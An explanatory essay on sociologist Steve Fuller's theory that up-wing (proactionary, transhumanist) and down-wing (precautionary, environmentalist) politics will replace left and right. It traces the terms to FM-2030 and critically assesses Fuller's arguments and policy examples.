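# Steve Fuller on up-wing and down-wing politics

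## Where do the terms "up-wing" and "down-wing" come from, and where did Fuller take them up?

Up-wing and down-wing are the two poles of a proposed political spectrum. Up-wingers want humanity to use science and technology to outgrow the limits of its biology and its planet. Down-wingers treat the Earth and inherited human nature as limits to respect. The futurist F. M. Esfandiary, who later called himself FM-2030, brought the word "up-wing" into use in 1973. Since 2012 the sociologist Steve Fuller has built a theory of political realignment around the same contrast. He predicts that left and right will each split in two and that the halves will recombine as up and down, replacing the old axis with one at right angles to it.

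Fuller holds the Auguste Comte Chair in Social Epistemology at the University of Warwick in England. Social epistemology is the study of how a society ought to organise its pursuit of knowledge. Fuller founded the field's first journal in 1987 and wrote the first book on it, according to the introduction to the Breakthrough Institute's interview with him, *The Rise of the Up-Wingers Part One* (2014). He trained in the history and philosophy of science and has lately written about the future of humanity, or "Humanity 2.0", according to *Steve Fuller*, a short profile from the American Social Science Research Council. His political theory starts from a dispute over what governments should do when the science is uncertain.

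### Transhumanism and two rules about risk

Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to go beyond the present limits of human bodies and minds. A 2015 Vice profile of FM-2030 credits the biologist Julian Huxley with coining the word in 1957. In *Up/Down Politics and Techno-Human Relations*, a critical history of up-wing thought, Alexander Thomas counts as transhumanists both the libertarian followers of the philosopher Max More and a social-democratic wing that James Hughes helped to develop. The two groups broadly agree on where technology should take people but disagree about markets, taxes and the state.

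Fuller's argument also depends on two rules for deciding whether to allow a new technology. Under the precautionary principle, a government may restrict an activity that could do serious harm before anyone has proved the harm. The idea seems to have begun in Germany, as the *Vorsorgeprinzip*, and many environmental treaties now include it. Some versions are stricter than others. In the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments agreed that where damage might be "serious or irreversible", a lack of full scientific certainty was no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. The Wingspread Declaration, which a group of scientists and campaigners drew up later in the decade, does not require the damage to be serious or the measures to be cost-effective. It also places the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity.

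More wrote his proactionary principle as a reply. It grew out of a 2004 summit of the Extropy Institute, a transhumanist organisation he had helped to found. The 2005 version, *The Proactionary Principle*, has ten component rules. More values people's freedom to innovate, so he puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to restrict a technology. Under the principle, decision makers must count the benefits lost through a ban as fully as the harm the technology might do, and must judge natural and man-made risks by the same standard. A government may limit an activity in proportion to its harm if that harm is both probable and severe, but More generally prefers repairing damage and compensating for it to prohibiting the activity.

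Both rules therefore allow a government to say no to a new technology. They differ on who has to prove what, and on whether a benefit that never arrives counts as a loss. More describes the precautionary principle in hostile terms. One version he gives, without naming anyone who holds it, would forbid every new technology until science had shown it to be harmless, which is much stricter than what governments signed at Rio.

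### FM-2030 and the 1973 manifesto

Esfandiary, born in Brussels in 1930 to an Iranian diplomat, had lived in seventeen countries by the age of eleven. He competed for Iran at the 1948 Olympics, worked for the United Nations on Palestine in the early 1950s and published three novels before he turned to writing about the future. He took the name FM-2030 because he expected to celebrate his hundredth birthday in 2030, and because he thought ordinary names tied people to ancestry and nation. Vice dates the change to 1970, while the Los Angeles Times (1989) described it as recent; he seems to have used the new name for years before making it official in 1988. He died of pancreatic cancer in 2000, and the cryonics foundation Alcor keeps his body frozen in Arizona.

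Esfandiary published *Up-Wingers: A Futurist Manifesto* in 1973, three years after his first futurist book, *Optimism One*. The title is a pun, and Bidoun's essay on his career, *The Future Takes Forever*, quotes the slogan that goes with it: "Neither Right nor Left — I am Up." The transhumanist David Wood reprinted the main passages in *Transcending left and right?* on his blog, dw2 (2018). In them, Esfandiary argues that conservatives and liberals quarrel over how to run society, but all accept the basic human condition and only try to "make life better within this predicament", which for him included ageing, death and confinement to one planet. To show how little the old labels covered, he asked whether scientists planning communities on other worlds belonged to the left or the right. He thought the question had no answer, and concluded that politics needed another direction.

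Esfandiary's "down" therefore includes nearly everybody. Thomas reads the manifesto as counting conservatism, liberalism and left-wing radicalism as "down", because each presumes some predicament that people must live with. Vice instead describes Down-Wingers as people who look to the earth and the past and want to preserve the planet. The passages that Wood reprints favour Thomas's reading, since in them Esfandiary sets Up against a single "Right/Left establishment" and doesn't describe a separate group devoted to nature. The Vice profile also discusses Fuller, and its writer may have attributed Fuller's environmentalist version of the down-wing to Esfandiary's older book.

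Esfandiary's programme was more collectivist than readers today might expect of a futurist. William Danks described it with growing dismay in *Optimism One; Up-Wingers*, a joint review of the two books for the American libertarian magazine *Reason*. Esfandiary wanted to abolish marriage and have communities plan births and raise children together. He suggested that young people might have to deposit sperm, eggs and body cells at a National Child Center. Houses, land and even stereos would become common property. A United Nations Technological Council would plan transport and communications, and communities would end competitive sport. Esfandiary expected "cybernation", the running of industry by computer-controlled machines, to create such abundance that nobody would need to redistribute wealth. Danks replied that people must produce goods before anyone can share them, and that using computers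 did not stop the programme from being socialist.

Danks had admired *Optimism One*, in which Esfandiary looked forward to the end of government, and still hoped to claim him for libertarianism. Danks's disappointment bears on Fuller's later prediction that libertarians and technocrats will join forces as up-wingers, because he was a libertarian who shared almost all of Esfandiary's hopes for technology but objected to the planning. The disagreement was there from the beginning, although one review is weak evidence about a coalition.

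Esfandiary kept out of party politics. In a short statement of up-wing aims from his website, reprinted in Mahmag's *FM2030- Esfandiari* (2006) and separate from the 1973 book, he wrote that up-wingers did not run for office or seek power but worked to inspire people and launch projects. He called for an end to ageing and death, the settlement of the solar system, electronic votes in which everyone decides important questions directly, and a world without nations. In a 1981 magazine article, excerpted in Gizmodo's *Up-Wing Priorities (1981)*, he expected that by about 2010 people would live indefinitely and die only by accident, and even then not permanently.

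### How the terms reached Fuller

Fuller came to the up-down contrast through the argument over risk. The opinion site Project Syndicate published his column *The Future of Ideological Conflict* in May 2012, just after the French presidential election. Fuller (2012) noted that "left" and "right" began as seating positions in the French National Assembly after 1789, and he took falling turnout in most democracies as a sign that the scheme might be obsolete. He proposed a new dividing line between precautionary policymakers, who try to prevent the worst outcome, and proactionary ones, who pursue the best opportunity. He added that both camps had given up on the old welfare-state promise that people could have as many children as they liked and count on a secure life for them.

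Fuller conceded in the column that both principles were still marginal to mainstream politics, but he thought they could shift the axis by ninety degrees, with traditionalists and communitarians at one end and libertarians and technocrats at the other. He did not mention FM-2030, and he called the new poles "down and up" only in the closing lines, where he described one group as rooted in the earth and the other as looking to the heavens.

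A longer article followed later that year in the *International Journal of Politics, Culture, and Society*. Fuller consulted web sources for it on 30 July, so he finished it after the column. In it he added the argument that left and right rest on different views of how the past determines the future, and that people on the left believe much more is possible than past experience makes probable. The camps on the new axis, which he called "precautionary" and "proactionary", also disagree about what human beings are to become. In his account, proactionaries seek more risk than the welfare state normally did, and precautionaries seek less. His reference list includes More's principle but nothing by Esfandiary.

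By the end of 2012, Fuller had described the rotation and the four factions in print and used the words "up" and "down", and the writer he had cited was More. In July 2013 he took the argument to the *Guardian*'s Political Science blog, in a piece the Breakthrough Institute reprinted as *The Proactionary Principle*. He gave the practical example of experiments at sea, on boats where vetted volunteers could agree by private contract to take risks that an ordinary institution would not approve. He insisted that the organisers publish every result, good or bad.

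The earliest known credit to FM-2030 comes a few months later, in "Ninety-degree revolution", Fuller's 2013 essay for the online magazine *Aeon*. The blogger prairiemary (2013) was already quoting it on 3 November, in *RED/BLUE versus BLACK/GREEN*. Fuller introduced FM-2030 as a "jet-setting Iranian playboy" and corporate consultant who had foreseen a shift to up-wing and down-wing priorities. The essay also gave the poles their colours, Black for the up-wing and Green for the down-wing. Fuller may well have known the manifesto earlier, since the last lines of the 2012 column resemble its imagery, but neither text from that year confirms it.

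In the sentences that prairiemary quotes, Fuller credits FM-2030 (Esfandiary) with the ninety-degree rotation. This seems too generous. In the manifesto passages that Wood and Thomas quote, Esfandiary rejects the whole left-right axis as obsolete rather than rotating it. The idea that left and right each split in half and the halves regroup appears to be Fuller's own, and it changes who belongs on each side. Libertarians and technocrats become up-wing, whereas Esfandiary would have left them behind with the rest of the old order. "Down", which for Esfandiary covered almost all existing politics, narrows to an alliance of traditionalists and communitarians whose main cause is environmentalism.

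In 2014 Fuller brought the scheme closer to practical politics, chiefly on the left. In April he published *Towards a Proactionary Welfare State* (Fuller, 2014) on the website of the Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective. A slightly shorter version appeared in a handbook from Policy Network, a British centre-left think tank under Peter Mandelson, one of the architects of New Labour. That year Fuller and the legal expert Veronika Lipinska also published the fullest statement of the scheme, *The Proactionary Imperative: A Foundation for Transhumanism*. The book combines an account of the rotating axis with theology (one section describes four styles of "playing God") and proposals for giving citizens a right, or even a duty, to take part in scientific research.

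The book also linked up-wing politics to transhumanism and down-wing politics to posthumanism, which here means the view that humans are one part of a web of life and have no special claim to master it. Thomas sees a change in kind between the manifesto and the book. Esfandiary's "up" was an imagined condition beyond every human predicament, whereas Fuller and Lipinska made it a position in present-day politics about how to reach that condition. Their version is easier to test because a claim about present-day politics has to fit real parties and voters.

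Fuller gave his plainest account of the terms' origin in October 2014, in a two-part interview with the Breakthrough Institute, an American think tank that favours technological answers to environmental problems. Asked where the up-down divide came from, he named FM-2030, who he said had concluded from space travel and telecommunications that the whole cosmos was open to humanity. He said the colour black came from "Black Sky Thinking", a phrase used by James Wilsdon at the British think tank Demos. Wilsdon was playing on "blue sky" research, which scientists pursue without an immediate application. Fuller extended the phrase to cover radically different assumptions about human beings themselves, including what environments they would need in space.

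In the Breakthrough Institute's *The Rise of the Up-Wingers Part Two*, Fuller also summed up the attitude behind More's proactionary principle as "No pain, no gain". He compared precaution to the doctor's oath to do no harm, applied to the whole environment. He would keep precaution as a side constraint on innovation, and whoever invoked it in a particular case would bear the burden of proof. He said European Union law had the two principles roughly the other way round.

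Fuller gave a TEDx talk in Reykjavik in May 2015 on the shift from left-right to up-down, according to University of Warwick's *Media*, a list of his recordings. *In Praise of Precipitatory Governance as a (Meta-)Principle of Responsible Innovation* (Fuller, 2018) returns to the precautionary principle and defines it as a ban on any innovation with great capacity for harm, whatever its benefits. This definition is closer to the strict version that More attacked than to the Rio wording, which includes a clause about cost. In August 2023, Fuller said on the podcast The Political Orphanage (2023) that the split that matters is between up-wing and down-wing, and that it depends on attitudes to risk and to human nature.

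## How are left and right supposed to turn into up and down?

Fuller's account of the realignment begins in the French National Assembly after 1789, where supporters of the King and the Church sat to the right of the president and their opponents to the left. In his Project Syndicate column, Fuller notes that the opponents agreed only on the need to reform France's institutions. He also connects the two sides with an old habit of associating the right hand with trust and the left hand with suspicion, since the right trusted the existing order and the left did not.

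Fuller thinks the labels "left" and "right" now each cover people who want very different things. In the Breakthrough Institute interview, he describes the left as an uneasy alliance of technocrats, who work from the top down, and communitarians, who work from the bottom up. He divides the right into traditionalists, who look to the past, and libertarians, who look to the future. He expects both alliances to break up and the four factions to regroup.

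| | Up-wing (Black) | Down-wing (Green) |
|---|---|---|
| Old left | Technocrats | Communitarians |
| Old right | Libertarians | Traditionalists |

Existing parties follow the rows of this table, and Fuller expects future parties to follow the columns. Nobody has to change their convictions for that to happen. Libertarians can still admire markets and technocrats can still trust experts, as long as both come to care more about something they already agree on. That might be the prospect of remaking people genetically or digitally. In *Review of Steve Fuller and Veronika Lipinska The Proactionary Imperative*, the sociologist Matthew David and Dora Meredith write that this prospect excites technocrats and free-marketeers but horrifies communitarians and traditionalists, and so divides each of the old alliances.

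### The past, the possible and the human

In his longer 2012 article, Fuller looks for the root of the left-right divide in its "political theology", roughly the inherited religious assumptions about time and human destiny beneath party programmes. One of these is the left's belief that far more is possible than is probable. Suppose every known society has had a poor class. That record makes a society without one improbable, and someone on the right will plan accordingly. Someone on the left will answer that the record covers only the arrangements people have tried so far.

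A reader's notes on the argument, *Summary of Fuller's* by louisgv, add two terms from the philosophy of induction. "Projectability" concerns which past patterns people may extend to new cases. The "straight rule", which the notes attribute to the right, is to expect past frequencies to continue. People on the left, by contrast, think that something new can emerge under suitable conditions. The notes are short and pseudonymous, but they fit Fuller's own summary of the article.

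Within the left, Fuller also calls socialists "realists" and liberals "antirealists" about the prospect of a best possible social order. In the philosophy of science, a realist thinks a good theory describes the world as it is, while an antirealist asks only that the theory work. In politics, this presumably means that socialists believe people can reach a best society, whereas liberals keep making improvements without assuming there is one to reach. Liberals start out on the left in this scheme, and today's libertarians claim descent from them, so a pact between libertarians and technocrats would reunite two branches of an older left.

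The old left and right argued over how to organise society but took the human body largely for granted. Fuller thinks the definition of a human being has now become a political question. In the column, he writes that precautionary people want to reacquaint humanity with its humble animal origins, while proactionary people want to hurry its departure from them by re-engineering human biology or replacing it with something more durable. Precautionary people also want a "sustainable" humanity, with fewer people who each have less impact on the planet, whereas proactionaries would let the population grow indefinitely as a series of "experiments in living".

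In their 2014 book, Fuller and Lipinska give this dispute a religious history. According to a blog review titled *God's a Hedge fund Manager, and I'm a Lab Rat*, they trace precautionary thinking to Darwin, who humbled humanity by placing it among the animals. They disagree with him and defend the older view that humans are distinct because only humans try to transcend their own nature. They see the medieval theologian Duns Scotus as a turning point because he narrowed the gap between God's qualities and human ones. If God and humans differ only in degree, people can hope to acquire more of God's qualities, and biological limits no longer look permanent. An atheist could reach the same politics without this theology.

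The book traces precaution to Darwin, yet Fuller told the Breakthrough Institute that precaution goes against the spirit of evolutionary theory because it means refusing to accept that change, including disruptive change, is normal. Fuller can hold both views if he thinks environmentalists learned humility from Darwin and ignored the rest, but then evolution doesn't clearly favour either pole.

### Why the poles depend on risk

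Fuller connects how much risk humans should take to what humans are. His 2014 essay on the welfare state credits Max More with the view that a capacity for calculated risk-taking raises humans above other creatures. Fuller pictures humanity as a seasoned gambler who keeps raising the stakes, loses only what he can afford and studies each loss for clues about the next bet. People who accept this picture will think a rule that treats risk mainly as a threat holds humans back from what makes them human, while those who see humans as one vulnerable species among many will think such risks endanger everything the species depends on.

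Fuller blames the philosopher John Rawls for turning the welfare state towards caution. Rawls argued that people who did not know their own place in society would choose arrangements that kept them from ending up too badly off, even if this limited how well anyone could do. Fuller sympathises but objects that people then approach uncertainty with fear rather than hope.

Precautionary policymakers treat scientific uncertainty as a reason to hold a technology back, whereas proactionary ones treat using the technology as a further test of the hypothesis. In the second part of the Breakthrough Institute interview, Fuller says that laboratory work, simulations and clinical trials provide only a map, and that some knowledge comes only from intervening in the real world. He reduces the whole difference to optimism or pessimism about people's ability to manage risk.

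Fuller's defence of the optimists is weak. He grants that people reason badly about probability but suggests that their errors may cancel out. He says promoters of very large engineering projects overestimate the benefits, which makes up for underestimating the costs, and so the projects get finished. But both errors make a project look better than it is, so they add up instead of cancelling. Finishing a project also doesn't show that it was worth building.

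Attitudes to risk probably cannot divide a whole political spectrum, either. Holbrook and Briggle, in *Knowledge kills action*, argue that the precautionary and proactionary principles are "not all that different" when governments use them to make policy. People's appetite for risk also varies with the subject. An environmentalist who opposes genetically modified crops may want to end economic growth, which would be an enormous social experiment. A libertarian who welcomes untested drugs may fear the effects of a new tax. Fuller's division depends on whether people are bold or cautious about technology in particular, which is a narrower trait than a general appetite for risk.

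The title of the longer 2012 article presents precaution as the new right and proaction as the new left. This follows from how Fuller defines the old terms, though it will surprise readers who think of environmentalists as left-wing. He defines the right as trusting the existing order and expecting the future to resemble the past, so its heirs are people who defer to nature in place of King and Church. People who want to redesign the body and settle space are the heirs of the left, which he defines by its belief that much more is possible than experience suggests. Fuller admits that many Greens hold views in keeping with the classical "Red" left, but he calls their message "very anti-Red" because they ask people to curtail their long-term aspirations as well as their daily consumption.

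### The signs Fuller offers

Fuller's first sign of a realignment, falling voter turnout, is the least informative. People may not vote because they distrust politicians, because the parties look alike or because they are content. Falling turnout may show that the old labels matter less to voters, but it doesn't show that voters are moving towards up-wing or down-wing politics. Fuller opened the column by conceding that the French presidential election had made the left-right division look as strong as ever.

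When the Breakthrough Institute asked Fuller for evidence in 2014, he pointed to an article in *The Atlantic* about the Pope's environmentalism. He thought the Pope's position looked progressive but was really an attempt to restore a presumed "natural order", expressed in the language of mutual dependency. This is better evidence, because it shows a traditionalist institution taking up a cause that communitarians on the left share. It became stronger the next year, when Pope Francis quoted the Rio Declaration in support of precaution in his encyclical *Laudato si'*. But popes had combined conservative teaching on the family with criticism of unrestrained markets since the nineteenth century, so the Church may not have moved very far.

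Fuller called the Breakthrough Institute "ideally poised" to broker the emerging up-wing alliance of technocrats and libertarians. He was being polite to his hosts, and the institute's suitability as a broker doesn't show that the two groups want an alliance.

Fuller acknowledged that even if elites wrote an up-wing manifesto, turning it into "a promising electoral prospect" would be "another matter entirely". Rich libertarians in Silicon Valley were moving their ventures beyond the reach of states, and technocrats still depended on trade unions and on groups that claim to speak for the poor. His example was President Obama's rescue of the American car industry, which he thought had secured Obama's victory in the 2012 election. Fuller would have let the industry fail, accepting the loss of many jobs in the short term, to give companies and governments a reason to develop electric cars.

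The Obama example counts against Fuller more than he allows. Obama was the sort of progressive technocrat Fuller needs in the up-wing camp, yet by Fuller's own account, Obama chose his voters' jobs over a gamble on innovation. Fuller also concedes that it is easier to win support for precaution, because it fits people's default intuitions and they grow more averse to risk as the danger gets closer to them. If so, the down-wing starts with an advantage among voters, and an up-wing party would have to persuade people to adopt an attitude most of them don't naturally hold.

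### Why this pairing and not another?

Four factions can form two pairs in three ways, because the technocrats can take any of the other three as their partner. If they join the communitarians, the result is the old left and right. If they join the libertarians, the result is up and down. They could also join the traditionalists, which would pair the communitarians with the libertarians.

Fuller's own descriptions make this last outcome look quite natural. He divides the left by whether people think power should run from the top down or from the bottom up, but he divides the right by whether people face the past or the future. If we divide the right by attitudes to power as well, traditionalists, as heirs to the supporters of King and Church, mostly accept authority from above, while libertarians want individuals to run their own affairs. Technocrats then belong with traditionalists, and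 communitarians with libertarians. Fuller gets up and down only by dividing the left by attitudes to time. Technocrats do face the future, but it is less clear that communitarians face the past, since many of the people who found communes and cooperatives hope to invent a new way of living.

Both halves of the alternative have precedents. Auguste Comte, the nineteenth-century philosopher after whom Fuller's chair is named, combined technocracy with tradition. He wanted scientific experts to guide society and designed a priesthood for it on the Catholic model. Anarchists and free-market liberals both complain that planners override local knowledge, as the anthropologist James C. Scott does in *Seeing Like a State*, which Fuller lists among his references in 2012.

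Readers of Fuller's *Aeon* essay arrived at something similar in a LessWrong forum discussion, *Up Vs Down is the new Left vs Right*. One commenter preferred a chart by the science-fiction writer David Brin, which sorts ideologies by their attitudes to state coercion and to property. Three of its corners are Stalinism, libertarianism and anarchism, and the commenter took the fourth to be something like medieval feudalism. These are close to extreme versions of Fuller's four factions. On coercion, the chart puts anarchists and libertarians on one side and Stalinists and feudal lords on the other.

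Fuller argues that technocrats and libertarians would choose each other because they share a taste for experiment. In *Social Democracy and Neoliberalism*, Fuller (2018) argues that the two movements in the title belong together but were divided by the spectre of Marxism. Both, he says, inherit a belief in social experimentation from the Fabians, the British socialists who favoured gradual reform. He makes a similar case about the United States in the Breakthrough Institute interview, where he says he thinks the federal government became proactionary in three stages: the Progressive movement, the New Deal and the Great Society programmes of the 1960s. Under the Great Society programmes, officials openly experimented on the population, for instance by sending children to schools outside their own neighbourhoods to mix classes and ethnic groups. Down-wingers seem to share a belief that there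 are natural and unnatural ways of being human, a phrase that prairiemary appears to take from the *Aeon* essay.

People who share a belief in experiments can still disagree about who may conduct them on whom. An entrepreneur risks money that investors have chosen to put up, but the families whose children took those buses had little choice. Fuller says he has no principled objection to coercion as long as those in power propose a positive goal and accept being judged by it. Libertarians do, and William Danks raised the same objection to Esfandiary's planned communities in the 1970s. The down-wing would face the same question about power, since communitarians want to govern themselves and traditionalists defer to established authority.

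So which groups ally depends on which dispute matters most to voters. If it is over whether to remake human beings and leave the Earth, Fuller's pairing follows fairly easily. If it is over surveillance or the concentration of power, communitarians and libertarians have more reason to work together.

### Does the new axis replace the old one?

The up-down axis is at right angles to the left-right axis, so we can't infer someone's position on one from their position on the other. This is why the table has four cells. Adding the new axis therefore doesn't remove the old one. To argue that up and down will replace left and right, Fuller also has to show that people will stop disagreeing over the issues that now divide left and right.

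Fuller's wording varies. In the column, he suggests that attitudes to risk could "reinvent" the distinction between right and left, which implies that the distinction survives with new content. In *The proactionary imperative*, Fuller and Lipinska (2014) make a stronger claim. Their first chapter's title calls precaution and proaction the century's "defining ideological polarity", although a defining polarity can leave room for others.

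David and Meredith say that up and down could fully replace left and right only if technology ended the class struggle by abolishing scarcity, since that struggle is about who gets what. They imagine 3D printers that supply everyone with food, medicine and houses. Politics could then become a debate about transforming humanity, but they note that this future has not arrived. New technology might even intensify the struggle, because the first life-extending treatments would be scarce and somebody would have to decide who received them.

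Other writers who use a similar axis mostly add it to the left-right one. The philosopher Rupert Read takes the precautionary side and names Fuller as an able representative of his opponents. In *Precaution vs Promethean*, Read expects the defining struggle of the century to set people who would keep seizing "powers from the gods" against people who would hold back. He argues that the leading forces of left and right share a faith in endless economic growth, but he calls the struggle between labour and capital "still very relevant" and treats it as part of a bigger picture. Thomas, whose sympathies are also down-wing, finds the up-down contrast useful alongside other ways of describing politics but rejects it as the choice that will define the future.

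In *A New Political Compass*, the Stanford political scientist Dan Zimmer is more explicit about how the two pairs relate. He says that up and down operate independently of left and right, and can be laid over them until the extremes, where visions of the future stop being compatible with human flourishing. For Zimmer, both left and right put human beings at the centre of politics. He applies the terms "up-winger" and "down-winger" only to people who have shifted their loyalty to life as a whole, which up-wingers understand as information to expand and down-wingers as a complex system to keep in balance.

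Many of Fuller's recruits would not qualify as up-wingers under Zimmer's definition. A Catholic traditionalist who believes that God gave humans a special dignity has not transferred any loyalty from humanity to life in general. Fuller himself might not qualify, since he tells environmentally minded up-wingers to begin by admitting that humans are special. Zimmer and Fuller use the same words for rather different groups, so Zimmer's axis supports Fuller's coalition less than the shared terms suggest.

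Two axes may also be too few. One commenter in the LessWrong discussion suspected that every combination of racist or anti-racist, transhumanist or opposed to altering human biology, and socialist or libertarian already exists. Those three questions divide people into eight groups, which may disagree about which question matters most. The commenter thought that alliances between interest groups described politics better than any spectrum, citing the Christian conservatives and radical feminists who campaigned together against pornography in the 1980s. Another replied that knowing whether someone is on the left or right still tells you something about their views, even if it leaves most of the variation unexplained.

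A more modest version of Fuller's claim survives these objections. At present, parties divide over left and right, and their members argue among themselves about technology. This could reverse, with parties dividing over up and down and their members arguing about markets and equality. Fuller has described something like this within transhumanism. IEET (2017), the website of a transhumanist think tank, announced an essay in which he describes "Liberalism 2.0" and "Socialism 2.0" competing inside the movement to decide what progressives should stand for.

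## What would an up-wing technology policy look like?

Fuller wants governments to stop treating precaution as their default. He told the Breakthrough Institute in 2014 that the precautionary principle treats the environment as a steady state, a habit he traces to early nineteenth-century scientific forestry. Foresters held that each generation should leave the next about as many trees as it had enjoyed. Fuller finds this patronising because it assumes that children most want to start with what their parents had. He says most innovation came from people who thought they had too few resources for their needs.

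The foresters' maxim is a rule about sustainable use, not precaution. A forester who counts trees knows fairly well what felling them will do, whereas the precautionary principle is for cases where nobody yet knows the effects. The maxim also leaves the next generation freer than Fuller allows, because people who inherit a forest can still choose to cut it down, a choice they wouldn't have if it were already gone. Shortages have led to famine as well as invention.

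Fuller also objects that precaution lets officials hide their exercise of power. They can constrain people's lives and blame the revenge of Nature instead of answering for the decision. That does happen, but officials who favour innovation can make a similar excuse. In the same interview, Fuller argues that failing to change in a changing world is a formula for extinction. A minister could use that argument to close a town's main employer and claim to have had no choice.

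The deepest disagreement is over loss. Fuller says proactionary people think of compensation for damages where precautionary people see irreversible loss. Defenders of precaution answer that some harms, such as death or the extinction of a species, cannot be compensated. Cancer patients may also go unpaid because the company whose chemicals made them ill has since gone bankrupt, or because they cannot prove which chemical was responsible.

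Repetition makes the problem worse. Someone who takes a 1 per cent risk of ruin a hundred times has only about a 37 per cent chance of avoiding it. Fuller himself compares humanity to a seasoned gambler who loses only what he can afford, and such a gambler must refuse some bets whatever the prize. The two sides may therefore disagree less about the rule than about how many technologies carry a risk of ruin.

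Thomas gives a reason to think there are many. He argues that people only partly understand complex systems, so a technology's social and economic effects often go well beyond what anyone can predict or control. But for the same reason, people can't reliably predict what happens when a government withholds a vaccine or a crop. This uncertainty favours caution only where the worst result of acting is plainly worse than the worst result of waiting.

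### Artificial intelligence and the day after Doomsday

In an essay on artificial intelligence for IEET, Fuller complains that the study of "existential risk", meaning threats to the survival of the species, has revived the precautionary principle. He mainly criticizes the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The reasoning reminds Fuller of Pascal's wager, in which a terrible enough outcome matters almost no matter how unlikely it is. He replies that humans aren't powerful enough to build a weapon that would kill everybody, and that they are strong enough to recover from their mistakes.

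Fuller would rather plan for recovery from a disaster. His model is Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation who asked during the Cold War how to rebuild after a nuclear war that killed a quarter to a half of the world's population. Kahn wanted people to develop the necessary technologies in advance. Fuller thinks the United States largely took this advice and benefited from it even though the war never came. His example is the internet, which he says engineers developed in case an attack brought down the telephone system.

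Fuller also borrows archaeology's distinction between "reliable" tools, which are overdesigned to withstand every expected stress, and "maintainable" tools, which are easy to repair after an unexpected disaster. He wants a maintainable society. Social scientists would describe imagined catastrophes to experts and lay people and ask what they would most need to keep. Innovation policy would then focus on ways to restore those things.

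This is sensible advice for power cuts and crop failures, but the history behind it is shakier. Paul Baran at RAND did design a network to survive a nuclear attack, but the officials who paid for the internet's forerunner, the Arpanet, mainly wanted researchers to share scarce computers. A more serious problem is that a recovery plan needs survivors. The war Kahn imagined would leave at least half of humanity alive, but Bostrom is concerned with the case in which nobody is left, and Fuller rules out that case without giving an argument. Unlike a bomb that has gone off, a hostile AI might also still be there the day after.

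In FUTURES Podcast's *Dawn of the Transhuman Era w/ Prof. Steve Fuller* (2020), a listener asked whether any technology deserved precaution and gave deadlier bioweapons as an example. Fuller answered that the same biology probably had "all kinds of wonderful" uses, and that he could offer nothing more general than an arms agreement signed by every country. Such an agreement would forbid a technology before it did harm, which is what most people mean by precaution. He is readier to welcome AI as a research tool. In FUTURES Podcast's *Thinking Through the Machine w/ Prof. Steve Fuller* (2025), he discusses how it is unlocking undiscovered knowledge in academic research.

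### From crops to starships

Genetically modified crops are Fuller's strongest example. He told the Breakthrough Institute that attempts to keep them out of the food system were "virtually superstitious". Farmers have altered species by selective breeding since civilisation began, and geneticists now understand the changes far better and can monitor them. He argues that if people did so well when they knew comparatively little, they should do better now that they know more. In 2016, reviewers for the US National Academies of Sciences supported him on food safety, finding no good evidence that the crops then on sale were riskier to eat than conventional ones.

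Fuller's argument from breeding proves less than he thinks. Genetic engineers can move a gene between species that would never cross, and companies can plant the result on millions of hectares within a few years, so a mistake could spread much faster than one made by a medieval farmer. The best reason for confidence is that scientists have tested particular crops, and precautionary rules are one way to make companies pay for the tests.

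Fuller would have refused to rescue the American car industry, for the sake of electric cars. But the rescue had little to do with precaution, because nobody doubted what closing the factories would do to the workers. It didn't rule out electric cars either. The government agreed in 2010 to lend Tesla 465 million dollars, and General Motors began selling its plug-in Chevrolet Volt at the end of that year, after the rescue. A state can evidently pay for something new without first letting the old firms collapse. Fuller prefers compensation to prevention, but he doesn't say in the interview what he would have offered the people who lost their jobs.

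Fuller denies that biodiversity has intrinsic value. In his view, species come and go, and evolution will always make new ones from recycled genetic material, so he finds the biologist E. O. Wilson's alarm about extinction closer to a doctrine of original sin than to Darwin. He thinks the genetic material of each species and a record of how its members lived are worth keeping, because both give engineers models to copy. A species could then die out as long as scientists could bring it back, a process the Harvard geneticist George Church calls de-extinction, and people would have life-forms "on tap".

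Even someone who values nature only for its usefulness has reasons to object. Bees pollinate crops and mangroves break storm waves only while they are alive and numerous, so storing their genomes would not preserve these benefits. After past mass extinctions, new species took millions of years to replace the old. De-extinction is also difficult. In 2025 Colossal Biosciences, a company Church co-founded, presented three pups as dire wolves, but they were grey wolves with twenty edits to their genomes. By requiring that extinction be reversible, Fuller also brings back the concern with irreversible loss that he set out to replace.

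Some transhumanists share these doubts. In *Political and Legal Prolegomena to an Extended Republic of Humanity, or Transhumanity*, Fuller recalls asking the futurist George Dvorsky in 2013 whether resurrecting the Neanderthals would add value to the world, since nearly everyone would count them as persons. Dvorsky supports making animals more intelligent, but he thought the Neanderthals would probably be miserable and that their time had passed.

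Fuller mentions geoengineering only in passing, as one way people might re-engineer the planet to flourish despite climate change. It would be a hard test of his faith in compensation, because a country that dimmed sunlight to cool itself might weaken the rains elsewhere, and farmers there would have to prove who had caused their drought.

His later environmental programme is milder. On the FUTURES Podcast he complained that transhumanists seemed to have given up on the Earth, and recommended ecomodernism, a high-tech environmentalism that aims to do more with less. In his view, humanity would show how exceptional it was by no longer depending on fossil fuels, biomass and dead animals. Many down-wingers would welcome the results even if they disagreed with his reason for wanting them.

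Fuller is also associated with Icarus Interstellar, a project whose members hope to launch a starship by 2100 on which people and other species could live indefinitely by renewing their own environment. He likes that it forces people to ask what sort of beings they could become in other environments. But the crew would have to live extremely cautiously. They couldn't import air or move on from spoiled soil, so each generation would have to hand on the same stock of water and oxygen, much as the foresters advised. When eight people sealed themselves inside Biosphere 2 in Arizona in 1991, the oxygen fell so low that the managers had to pump more in, which nobody could do for a ship between the stars.

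### A state that takes risks

A libertarian could accept much of this and would have let the car makers fail, but Fuller disagrees with libertarians about the state. He told the Breakthrough Institute that describing the welfare state as a safety net may have been good public relations after the Second World War but misrepresented what it did, which was to use taxes, incentives and coercion, especially in health and education, to prepare people for future challenges. He accepts this kind of coercion when it serves a stated positive goal.

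In his 2018 article on social democracy, Fuller sees the same attitude in universal credit, a recent British benefit system he associates with the Conservative politician Iain Duncan Smith. The word "credit" suggests that the state is investing in claimants and expects them to provide for themselves eventually. Officials also monitor claimants, an intrusion that Fuller thinks the Fabians would have appreciated.

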